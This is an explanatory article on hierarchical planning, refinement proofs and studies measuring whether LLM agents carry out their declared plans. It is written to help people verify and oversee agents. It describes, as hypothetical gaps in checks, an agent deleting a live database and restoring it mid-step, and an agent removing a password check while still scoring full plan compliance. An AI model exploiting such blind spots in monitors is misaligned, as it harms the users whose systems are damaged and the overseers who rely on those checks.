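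Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe ChatHTN as provably sound. By their definition, a plan satisfies a compound task if the task's declared effects hold once the actions generated for it have finished. The actions no longer have to come from a fixed set of methods. The soundness claim assumes that someone has declared the effects of each compound task. It applies to the real world only if those effects capture what people want and the descriptions of the state and the primitive actions are accurate. The planner checks plans only in its own model, before anything is executed.

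If the backup step has no stored methods but its declared effects include the frame condition, the verifier would reject a run that wipes the server. It would still accept a run that deletes the database and restores it from n, because it checks only the state when the task finishes.

A causal link, in the formalism of Bercher and colleagues, would exclude this detour. It marks a fact that one step supplies and a later step needs, and no step in between may remove that fact. If the initial plan contains a link that protects d from start to finish, decomposition has to preserve the link, so no solution can delete the database even temporarily.

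Generated decompositions can also cause problems for methods that worked before. The hand-written methods of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues gave correct plans without verifiers as long as the planner never called ChatGPT. Once it did, some plans failed to achieve their tasks, even when most of the decompositions came from the hand-written methods, so the team placed verifiers after those methods as well. Even one generated decomposition can apparently make a reliable set of methods unreliable.

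Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN with an older model, gpt-4-turbo, on one problem in each of three domains, allowing up to five attempts per test. When they removed either one method or all the methods for one task, ChatHTN eventually found a plan in every case, although one logistics case took all five attempts. In separate tests, they made each problem unsolvable. ChatGPT still proposed action sequences, but the verifiers stopped the planner from accepting them. The same prompt rarely produced the same output twice, even with the randomness setting at zero.

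The model can also supply everything, including the derivation. In early 2025, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues tried this in *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning*, using Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B on problems from 15 domains of the 2023 planning competition. They scored the action sequence and the decomposition separately with the competition's verifier. The model produced 25 correct plans, 18 of them in a single domain, but no correct decompositions. The paper gives the success rate for plans as 4 per cent in its results and 3 per cent in its abstract.

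The model made a single attempt at each problem, without feedback, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It still illustrates how an action sequence can reach the goal without a valid derivation from the task. Later hybrid systems give language models a narrower role. ChatHTN checks what the model contributes. Meneguzzi and colleagues argue that reliable use requires coupling models with sound search, and in their approach the model's errors can affect only the speed of the search.

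### Written procedures as methods

Many organisations write procedures for recurring jobs, and an agent can load similar instructions from a skill file, a document that describes how to do one kind of task. A procedure for the backup step might be to list the backups, check their expiry dates, delete the expired ones, and confirm that last night's backup is still there. This is a method written in words, since it names a task and the smaller steps that should replace it.

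Such a procedure can remove a lot of uncertainty. Under this one, n doesn't count as old because it hasn't expired. But each entry in the procedure is another high-level step in ordinary language. "Delete the expired ones" leaves the agent to choose the command, and a file pattern that matches too much could delete n or d along with the expired ones.

Yagubyan's results suggest that clearer instructions make agents more consistent, though the evidence is indirect because it comes from clearly specified tasks rather than written procedures. The arguments that agents passed to their tools had an average consistency of 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Yagubyan concludes that making a task less ambiguous improves consistency more than switching models does. A consistency of 0.72 still leaves considerable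 room for variation.

A procedure also seldom explicitly restricts the agent to the entries it lists. Bercher and colleagues mention a variant of task network planning in which the planner may insert tasks that no method calls for, so the methods determine what has to happen but not what else may happen. Similarly, an agent with a written procedure could complete all four entries and also delete a log folder to free up space, without omitting anything the procedure required.

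Dividing the entries into smaller ones doesn't solve this by itself, as the three levels of AdaPlan-H show. Task network planning replaces tasks until only primitive actions with fixed descriptions remain. A procedure reaches that level only where it gives an exact command, such as one that deletes o1 by name. The agent then has nothing to interpret in that entry, but it may still run a different command or an extra one.

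## What a proof of refinement covers

A method set determines which runs carry out a step, but doesn't by itself guarantee that those runs achieve the step's purpose. Banihashemi and colleagues connect the runs to the purpose with a refinement mapping, which assigns a program to each step and translates each high-level property into a formula about the detailed state. The program can leave choices open, such as which of several roads to take, and each completed execution of it is a refinement of the step.

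### The mapping in the delivery example

In the paper's example, shipment 123 must go from a warehouse to a café. At the coarse level, the agent can take one of three routes or deliver the shipment. Route A runs from the warehouse to a location called L2, and routes B and C both run from L2 to the café. The detailed level, which the mapping relates to the coarse one, adds individual roads, road closures, the weather, unloading and signing.

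| Coarse description | Detailed description |
|---|---|
| Take route A | Take any road to L1, then any road on to L2 |
| Take route B | Take any road to L3, then any road on to the café |
| Take route C | Take any road to L4, then any road on to the café |
| Deliver the shipment | Unload it, then get a signature |
| The shipment is delivered | It is unloaded and signed for |
| The shipment has priority | The weather is bad or the shipment is express |

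A coarse state matches a detailed state if each high-level property holds in the coarse state exactly when its formula holds in the detailed one. The detailed description may leave some facts open, so several possible worlds can fit it. The coarse description is a sound abstraction if each of those worlds has a coarse counterpart that matches it at the start and after every step. A step must also be possible at the coarse level exactly when the agent can execute its program to the end at the detailed level.

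To prove soundness, one has to establish three things about the detailed description:

1. The translation of every fact in the coarse starting state is true at the start.
2. After any sequence of refined steps, the translated precondition of a step holds exactly when its program has an execution that finishes.
3. Every such execution changes the translated properties in the way the coarse description predicts.

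The precondition of the delivery step is that the shipment is at its destination. This translates into the precondition for unloading, and unloading makes it possible to get a signature, so the program can finish whenever the step is possible. Afterwards the shipment is unloaded and signed for, which is what "delivered" translates to. If the detailed description allowed for the customer being out, the second condition would fail, because the shipment could be at the café with nobody to sign. The coarse description would then need an extra precondition before anyone could prove it sound.

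### Refining one step at a time

The coarse description implies that the agent can take route A, take route C and deliver, and that the shipment then counts as delivered. Soundness guarantees that at least one refinement of this plan ends with the shipment unloaded and signed for. A further result lets the planner find such a refinement by choosing any refinement of the first step, then any refinement of the second step from the state it has reached, and so on. No earlier choice can make a later step impossible, and the final state has the property the coarse plan was meant to achieve.

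This works because, in a sound abstraction, all refinements of the same steps have the same effects on the high-level properties. By the second condition above, whether the next step is possible depends only on those properties, so it doesn't matter which refinement the planner chose earlier. In the example, the planner can choose the two roads through L1, then the two roads through L4, then unloading and signing, without going back to change the first pair. If each of the three steps had ten candidate runs, a planner that settles the steps separately would examine at most 30 runs, instead of up to 1,000 combinations.

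For this result to hold, the designer has to choose high-level properties that end up the same under every permitted refinement of a step. If the coarse description also recorded how much fuel the van had left, two roads of different lengths would lead to different high-level states, and the abstraction would no longer be sound.

The result also covers only what the coarse description implies, not everything it leaves possible. Shipments with priority can't take route B, but the coarse description leaves open whether shipment 123 has priority, so the plan "take route A, take route B, deliver" is compatible with it. The plan has no refinement, because at the detailed level the shipment is express and express shipments can't take a road to L3. An approver who accepted this plan because the coarse description didn't rule it out would have approved a plan that nobody could carry out. Adding the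 missing fact about priority and a full list of the routes removes the problem. The abstraction is then also complete, meaning roughly that the coarse description captures everything the detailed one implies about high-level steps and properties.

### Refinement mappings in program verification

Computer scientists use the same idea to prove that a program or a circuit implements its specification. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, define implementation as requiring that the specification allow every externally visible behaviour of the implementation. A refinement mapping takes the implementation's detailed states to the specification's coarser ones. It must preserve the visible part of each state, send starting states to starting states, and send each detailed transition either to a transition that the specification allows or to no change. A further condition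 covers requirements that something eventually happens, for instance that an item enters a queue whenever there is room. The other conditions concern only single states and pairs of states, so a proof about infinitely many behaviours becomes a proof about individual transitions. The method was already well established by the mid-1980s, according to Lamport's note on the paper, and Abadi and Lamport added a completeness theorem. A correct implementation can lack a refinement mapping, for example because the specification keeps a record of past events that the implementation doesn't need. The theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, one can always make a mapping possible by adding bookkeeping variables that leave the visible behaviour unchanged.

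### One good refinement or all of them

A proof that one good refinement exists is enough for a planner that chooses the refinement itself, as angelic semantics assumes, but not for someone who approves a plan and leaves that choice to an agent. The downward refinement property and the basic theorem about sound abstraction both give a guarantee of the planner's kind. But the agreement between refinements that makes step-by-step refinement possible also gives the approver something. Let R(p) contain the refinements of plan p that the agent can execute to the end, and let m(φ) be the translation of a high-level property φ. In a sound abstraction:

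(∃ r ∈ R(p) : m(φ) holds in result(s₀, r)) ⇒ (∀ r ∈ R(p) : m(φ) holds in result(s₀, r))

If one refinement ends with the shipment delivered, all of them do. Abadi and Lamport's definition of implementation also covers every behaviour. It suits a customer who receives a finished circuit and can't see inside it.

The formula leaves out executions that start and never finish. An agent could choose a first road from which no open road continues, and get stuck halfway through a step that another choice would have completed. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) deals with this problem in a setting where the environment also makes choices. It treats the agent's choices as angelic and the environment's, which the agent can't control, as "devilish". Its example is a driver who wants to get from location 11 to location 13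 and may have a flat tyre on any stretch of road. The short way goes through location 12, which has no spare, so it works only if no tyre goes flat on the first stretch. A longer way through locations 21, 31 and 22, which all have spares, works whether or not a tyre goes flat.

The main planning theorem in the 2023 paper concerns plans of this safer kind. If the agent has a coarse strategy that succeeds however the environment reacts, and always has some way to complete each step, then there is a detailed strategy that also succeeds however the environment reacts. The theorem therefore covers every reaction of the environment, but it asserts only that some good strategy exists for the agent. A stricter condition in the same paper requires every execution of a step's program to finish, so that even a "dumb executor" could carry it out. Because this may seem too restrictive, the paper offers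 the weaker condition, that some way to complete the step exists, as an alternative. The weaker condition is enough for a planner, but an approver can no more control the agent's choices than the flat tyres, so the relevant condition is the stricter one, together with a proof that every possible outcome is acceptable.

A proof that one good refinement exists leaves the approver relying completely on the agent's judgement to choose it. Requiring every refinement to be acceptable removes that reliance. This treats even a cooperative agent like a hostile environment, but it doesn't assume that the agent will choose badly. Most agents will try to pick a refinement that the approver would like, and a capable one will usually succeed.

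### Effects with no high-level name

Even a guarantee about every refinement covers only the properties that the coarse description contains. For example, a coarse description of the server might have one step, "clean up", and one property, "clean-up due", which translates as "o1 and o2 are both present". The step is possible when clean-up is due, and afterwards clean-up is no longer due. The step's program deletes o1, then o2, and then may or may not delete last night's backup, n.

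This description meets all three conditions for a sound abstraction. Both expired backups are present at the start, the program can finish exactly when both are present, and both are gone after every execution. Every refinement therefore has the high-level effect that the description gives. But one refinement destroys n, and the proof would still hold if the program could also delete d. The coarse vocabulary includes neither n nor d, so no theorem about the coarse properties can refer to them.

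The administrator could also ask for the property "last night's backup exists", which translates as "n is present". The two refinements would then differ on a high-level property, so no coarse description could be a sound abstraction under this mapping. The simplest repair is to change the program so that it never deletes n. If both refinements have to stay, Banihashemi and colleagues give a designer two options. The first is to split the step into several, each with refinements that match on the high-level properties. The administrator would then have to choose between steps such as "delete the expired backups" and "delete the expired backups and last night's". The second is to use more abstract properties, so that the difference no longer shows at the coarse level. Here that would mean dropping the new property, which restores a valid proof but hides the choice. Both are legitimate ways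 to build an abstraction, but only the first helps someone who cares about n.

The proof also doesn't cover what happens in the middle of a step, because the two levels have to match only where steps begin and end. It therefore wouldn't rule out the detour described earlier, in which the agent deletes the database and restores it.

seL4, a formally verified operating-system microkernel, is a practical case. Its developers state that the binary code of its ARM and RISCV64 versions correctly implements the behaviour in its abstract specification "and nothing more". They also warn that formal proofs prove "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean or what you want". seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted. It assumes that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct and that the hardware works to specification, and it leaves out the details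 of how the processor manages its caches. These limits don't make the proof weak, since it rules out a very large class of errors. They do mean that someone has to read the specification and the assumptions before relying on it. A proved relation between two descriptions of a server would have the same limitation, since it would hold for the real server only if the detailed description were accurate.

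### What a worded step lacks

For "Clean up the old backups", a programmer could write the lower half of this apparatus by describing the effects of the deletion command and taking the starting state from an inventory of the server. The upper half is just a sentence, with no program assigned to the step, so R(p) is undefined. No formula is assigned to "old" either, so nobody can test whether the step's intended effect holds in a detailed state. Each of the three conditions for soundness begins with a translation, so without a mapping they can't be checked and no theorem can be stated.

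Abadi and Lamport give a small example of the same gap. One specification requires a register to start with the integer −3, and another requires it to start with the bits 1111100. Whether the second implements the first can't be decided without a rule for reading bits as an integer. For the register, one line of documentation is enough to state that rule. "Old" could be defined just as exactly, for example as "past its expiry date", but an approved plan rarely includes such a definition, and it would need one for each high-level word.

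A refinement relation can be used to judge an agent only if it is independent of what the agent does. The language model turns the step's sentence into commands, so one could treat the model as the mapping and define the step's refinements as all the runs the agent might produce in response. This relation is definite, at least in principle, but useless to an approver, because every run the agent produced would count as a refinement, even one in which it deleted the live database by mistake.

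Even with a mapping, an observer can't always tell which high-level step an agent has carried out. Banihashemi and colleagues consider a step A whose program is "do C or D" and a step B whose program is "do D or E". If the observer sees D, the agent could have carried out either step. To rule this out, the paper requires that different steps have no refinements in common, even in part, that no finished refinement can be extended into a longer one, and that every refinement cont
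ains at least one action. Under these constraints, each run made up of finished steps corresponds to exactly one sequence of high-level steps, which a monitoring program could report to a manager. Without any mapping, people must judge how a run matches a plan, and careful people can disagree.

### Abstractions written by a language model

A language model could write the missing coarse description, as LODGE does for robot tasks. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, tested a related ability. They gave GPT-4o a detailed planning domain and problem in PDDL, a short description of the domain, and a purpose in ordinary English, such as abstracting over the kinds of transport and accommodation. The model had to write a coarser domain and problem that served the purpose, without feedback or a chance to correct its mistakes.

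The 35 test examples were new, so the model could not have seen them in training, and each ran five times. An automatic validator checked the syntax of the output, and a planner then tried to find a plan for the abstract problem. Human experts compared each result with a knowledge engineer's sample answer. They scored how much of the required change the model made correctly and how much of the rest it left unchanged. The table averages the published scores over the examples in each category.

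| Kind of abstraction | Illustration | Examples | Changes made correctly | Rest left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a parameter | Leave the view out of hotel-room bookings | 10 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Merging alternative actions | Booking a hotel or an Airbnb becomes booking accommodation | 8 | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Merging a sequence | Entering a username and then a password becomes logging in | 11 | 80.1% | 91.5% |
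| Merging alternative sequences | Preparing and holding a workshop on campus or online becomes delivering it | 6 | 60.8% | 97.2% |

The prompts for all but the first category included one worked example. Without the example, the score for merging alternative actions was 91.0 per cent. These percentages measure parts of an answer, so a score of 80 per cent doesn't mean that four in five abstractions were right. One wrong precondition can make an abstraction unsound.

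The model was better at combining actions than at combining the properties that go with them. When merging sequences, the model usually grouped the actions correctly, and the planner found the right high-level plan, but the model often kept more separate properties than it needed. In the hardest category, most of the mistakes were in new properties that had to stand for combinations of old ones. These properties matter most for a guarantee because they determine what a proof can cover. The model's near-perfect results came from removing a parameter, which makes the vocabulary smaller. Once the view is removed from the hotel domain, no plan or proof at that level can distinguish a room facing the ocean from one facing the garden.

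Some of the purposes had more than one correct answer. In a cooking example, the model had to group washing, chopping, marinating and grilling into two steps, "prepare" and "cook", and the experts accepted marinating as part of either. A person who approved "prepare" would not know from the word whether it included marinating. The model also justified its choices in ordinary language, but the justification was sometimes inconsistent with the domain the model had produced. A reader who approved the justification could therefore have approved a different abstraction from the one in the file.

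Nobody proved any of the abstractions sound. The model didn't write a refinement mapping, and the experts judged the results by comparing them with the sample answers. Finding an abstract plan shows that the abstract problem has a solution, but it isn't evidence that the solution has a refinement. Current models would probably score higher than GPT-4o, which was already an older model when the study appeared, but under the same procedure their scores would still rest on the experts' judgement and not on a proof.

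The study describes how a proof could work. An output would count as correct if some mapping made it a sound and complete abstraction of the original domain and met formal constraints expressing the purpose. The test problems have finitely many objects and fully specified starting states, so, given a mapping, a model checker (a program that examines all of a system's reachable states) should be able to verify the abstraction. Banihashemi and colleagues report that Luo has built such a system for finite domains. Given the detailed domain and a mapping, it determines whether a sound and complete abstraction exists, and it handled medium-sized problems in reasonable time.

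Such a check wouldn't depend on who wrote the abstraction, so an unreliable model could propose mappings and a reliable program could reject the bad ones. The purpose would still have to be stated formally. For the travel example, the paper sketches constraints under which booking either a hotel or an Airbnb completes the accommodation booking, and neither may appear as a separate step. The user asked for this in one English sentence, and a person would have to confirm that the constraints mean the same as that sentence.

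## Measuring whether agents carry out their plans

A plan in words has no refinement relation, so nobody can prove that a run carries it out. Researchers can still choose their own matching rule and count how often agents satisfy it. This measures plan compliance, the degree to which a run matches its plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured it for agents that fix software bugs, and *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured it for household, web and programming tasks.

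### Scoring a bug fix against a four-phase plan

SWE-agent is a program through which a language model can read files, edit code and run commands to fix a reported bug. Its standing instructions contain a plan with four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the application's code to fix the bug.
4. Validation: run the new tests, and write more, to check the fix.

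Nothing enforces this plan. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 SWE-agent runs on real bugs from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, and rates may differ for stronger models. Each model worked under eight settings: no plan, the standard plan, and six variations of the standard plan. The variations left out reproduction, left out validation, added runs of the existing tests at the start and end, added a closing summary, moved the patch ahead of reproduction, or added a reminder every five steps.

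A program sorts each action into a phase by fixed rules. Opening a file counts as navigation, and any edit to the application's code counts as a patch. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first patch and as validation afterwards. Running tests that already existed falls outside the standard plan.

Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of phases, and A the set of phases and other kinds of action that occur in the run. The position iₖ is the step at which the plan's k-th phase first occurs. Three scores compare the run with the plan:

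Phase compliance: PPC = |Φ ∩ A| / |Φ|

Order compliance: POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m

Phase fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ A|

Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur at all. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, so order compliance is the largest share of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order. Phase fidelity falls when the run contains kinds of action that the plan doesn't list. Overall plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

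PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

The paper illustrates the scores with two faulty runs. In one, the agent writes tests in steps 1 to 4, reads the code in steps 5 to 7, edits it at step 8 and starts validating at step 10. All four phases occur, so phase compliance is 1. Listed in the plan's order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence, such as 1, 8, 10, has length 3, so order compliance is 3/4. With no unlisted kinds of action, overall compliance is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

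In the other run, the agent reads the code in steps 1 to 3, edits it at step 4 and submits. Two of the four phases occur, in the right order, so phase compliance and order compliance are both 1/2. Overall compliance is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63. Neither run fixed its bug. By the same formulas, an agent that only opened files and then stopped would score about 0.40, so an agent can get a middling score by doing very little work.

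### How closely four models kept to the plan

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small went through the phases most reliably, and its score dropped mainly because it also ran existing tests. GPT-5 mini ran existing tests too, and it often skipped reproduction, especially on easier bugs. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it frequently skipped or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance.

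The table gives average overall compliance under the other six settings that include a plan. In each cell, the first number is for runs that fixed the bug and the second is for runs that didn't. Adding a summary barely changed the scores of GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Devstral-small, so the summary column is also a fair guide to these models' scores under the standard plan.

| Model | Summary added | No reproduction | No validation | Existing tests added | Patch moved earlier | Reminders |
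|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

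Some of DeepSeek-R1's low scores are due to malformed tool calls and have little to do with plans. The model wrote malformed calls on 349 bugs when the plan lacked a reproduction step and on 413 when the plan included a summary, and repeated errors ended the runs.

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032) complied significantly more in successful runs than in failed ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in failed runs, probably because it kept to the plan on hard bugs and took shortcuts on easy ones.

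A high score doesn't show that the agent was following the plan, because a model may go through some or all of the same phases without being given one. With no plan in the instructions, most Devstral-small runs still went through the four phases in order, with other actions in between. GPT-5 mini went through only some of the phases, often skipping reproduction, while the two DeepSeek models mostly read the code and patched it. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, but the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and large for DeepSeek-R1, so a plan can help even an agent that follows it poorly.

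Without the plan, each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after Liu and colleagues accounted for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then repeatedly patched and tested without success.

Changing the plan makes it easier to tell whether an agent is following the plan or its own habits. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small's successful runs scored 1.00 for phases and order but only 0.53 for fidelity, because the agent carried out every listed phase but also added others, including reproduction in many runs. It wrote reproduction tests less consistently than it did with no plan, so the omission had some effect. GPT-5 mini's compliance was highest under this plan, which is unsurprising because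 it tends to skip reproduction anyway. A compliance score can therefore rise because the plan has become closer to what the agent already does.

Agents succeed less often with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Adding existing tests at the start also lowered DeepSeek-V3's success, apparently because the long test output led it to work on the test environment instead of the bug.

The results for the reordered plan are harder to interpret. Devstral-small usually kept writing reproduction tests before patching, contrary to its instructions. But the sorting rule counts a new test written after the first patch as validation. If the program applied this rule literally, an agent that followed the reordered plan would appear to have skipped reproduction and would score 0.83, while one that kept the old order would score 0.91. DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs under the reordered plan and 191 under the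 standard one, but this difference disappeared after the correction for random variation.

Reminders raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left the other models' compliance about the same, but they improved success for every model. This fits the idea that a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages accumulate after it, although the reminders may also have helped simply by repeating good advice.

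SWE-bench Pro has harder bugs, and its designers tried to choose ones that models are less likely to have seen in training. Liu and colleagues started with 266 of its Python bugs and kept the 31 that at least one model could fix under the standard plan. Compliance across all settings was 13 per cent lower on average than on SWE-bench Verified. The DeepSeek models often alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample is small and excludes bugs that none of the models could fix.

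### A plan as text and a plan that controls execution

SWE-agent's plan came from its designers, but Oota and colleagues had models write their own plans and tested whether it matters who or what decides the next step. They used three models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, again not the strongest available. The four benchmarks were ALFWorld (134 household tasks in a text simulation), Mind2Web (1,341 web tasks), WebArena (204 web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (500 bugs). They normally ran each experiment three times with different random seeds.

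In the baseline condition, the model receives no plan and picks one action at a time in response to what it observes, a loop known as ReAct. In the plan-as-text condition, the model first writes a plan, which then sits in the context of the same loop. In the enforced condition, ordinary program code takes over the order of work, using one of four patterns:

- Predefined: the program goes through a fixed list of steps without changing it.
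- Sequential: the program has the model carry out one step, then lets it revise the remaining ones.
- Hierarchical: the program breaks the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
- Search: the program tries up to four competing plans from a fresh start, and a language-model judge picks the most promising result.

For the plan-as-text condition, a rule-based matcher checked whether every step in the plan had a matching action, in the planned order. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, overall and by plan length.

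| Benchmark | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
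| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three benchmarks, which excludes Gemma-4's 12.1 per cent on SWE-bench. For WebArena, the paper's text reports rates of 65.6 to 69.1 per cent and plans averaging under four steps, but its table shows rates as low as 42.2 per cent and plans averaging at least five steps. The WebArena figures therefore deserve less trust than the others.

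Longer plans did worse almost everywhere, partly because a run passes only if every step matches. If an agent had an independent 80 per cent chance of matching each step, it would pass 41 per cent of the time with four steps and 11 per cent with ten. DeepSeek-V4's decline on ALFWorld from four or five steps to six or seven is about what this would predict, while the other two models' declines are much steeper. Every run also had a limit of 24 actions, which left less room for long plans.

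Enforced execution usually led to more completed tasks. The next table gives success rates in per cent, and its last column shows the best of the four enforced patterns.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan as text | Predefined, enforced | Best enforced pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 79.6 (search) |
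| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 (search) |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.2 (search) |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 (predefined) |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |
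| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 58.0 (search) |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 57.7 (search) |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 37.8 (hierarchical) |

Including a plan only as text in the context made little difference to success. Oota and colleagues attribute the gains in the last column to executing the plan's structure, but the explanation seems more complicated. The predefined pattern holds the agent to a fixed list most strictly, yet its gains over a plan as text were modest except with Gemma-4, and on WebArena it sometimes did worse. Most of the largest gains came from patterns that break a task down or try several approaches.

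Search also gets more attempts, 3.35 per task on average. To test whether the extra attempts explain its advantage, Oota and colleagues gave the baseline agent three attempts and had the same judge pick one. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate only to 52.6 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent for search. On SWE-bench, the repeated baseline did slightly better than search, at 41.0 per cent compared with 40.0 per cent.

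Agents often left plans unfinished even when the program enforced them. Agents using the predefined pattern completed the whole plan in 54 to 73 per cent of ALFWorld runs, 3 to 9 per cent of Mind2Web runs and 1 per cent of SWE-bench runs. The program controls which step comes next, but it can't ensure that the agent gets through all the steps before it runs out of actions. The model still chooses the actions within each step.

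Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the quality of the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. The judge received the goal, the available tools and the plan, but not the run, much like a person who has to approve a plan. Its ratings were almost no help in predicting which tasks would succeed. Across all patterns and both models tested, the correlation between quality and success was never stronger than 0.181, and it was often close to zero or negative. DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans had an average rating of 2.84 and succeeded 64 per cent of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91 per cent of the time. Most averages were above 2.4, and correlations tend to be weak when one variable varies so little. Plan quality may still matter, because the judge may have been unable to tell good plans from mediocre ones.

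### Whether two people agree that a run followed its plan

All these rates depend on the matching rule, so Oota and colleagues compared their matcher with human judgement. Two annotators independently judged whether each of 100 ALFWorld runs from the plan-as-text condition had preserved the plan's structure, and they agreed on 71 of the runs.

Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. If two people each answered "yes" to most runs without reading them, they would still often give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

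κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if each annotator gave the same proportion of "yes" answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.35, which implies an expected rate of about 55 per cent. Their agreement was therefore about 16 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 45.

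The matcher's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other. Oota and colleagues reasonably infer that the matcher has no large bias of its own. It also means that a pass rate of 27 per cent reflects one defensible reading of "followed the plan", and another careful reader could get a noticeably different rate. ALFWorld should be one of the easier environments in which to judge this, since its actions are short commands such as taking a mug or opening a drawer.

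In the bug-fixing study, two annotators labelled 320 actions without seeing the program's labels. Agreement among the two people and the program was almost perfect, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.99. The annotators' task was easier, though, than deciding whether a whole run had done what the plan meant. They sorted single actions into four phases with fixed definitions, and a person who knows the rules can usually tell whether a command edits application code.

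The sample also left out the harder cases. It included only the first action in each phase, from 20 runs per model. The 80 runs yielded 320 actions, so every sampled run must have contained all four phases, although many runs in the study skipped at least one.

Liu and colleagues therefore got reliable labels by replacing the plan's meaning with a small set of categories. Oota and colleagues stayed closer to the plan's wording and found that people disagree about it. A person who approves "fix the bug" cares about more than whether some code changed, so an approver's question is more like the one in the ALFWorld study.

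### Full marks for a harmful run

A run can do serious damage and still receive a perfect score under either rule. Suppose an agent reads the relevant files, writes a failing test, fixes the bug, removes a password check from the same application and then runs its new test successfully. Removing the password check changes application code, so it counts as part of the patch phase. All four phases occur in order and nothing falls outside them, so overall compliance is 1.

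Even an action of an unlisted kind lowers overall compliance only slightly. Phase fidelity counts kinds of action, not individual actions, so one unlisted kind lowers it from 1 to 4/5, whether the agent does it once or fifty times. In an otherwise perfect run, overall compliance is then about 0.93, which is higher than the 0.91 for the earlier run in which the agent's only deviation was writing its tests too soon.

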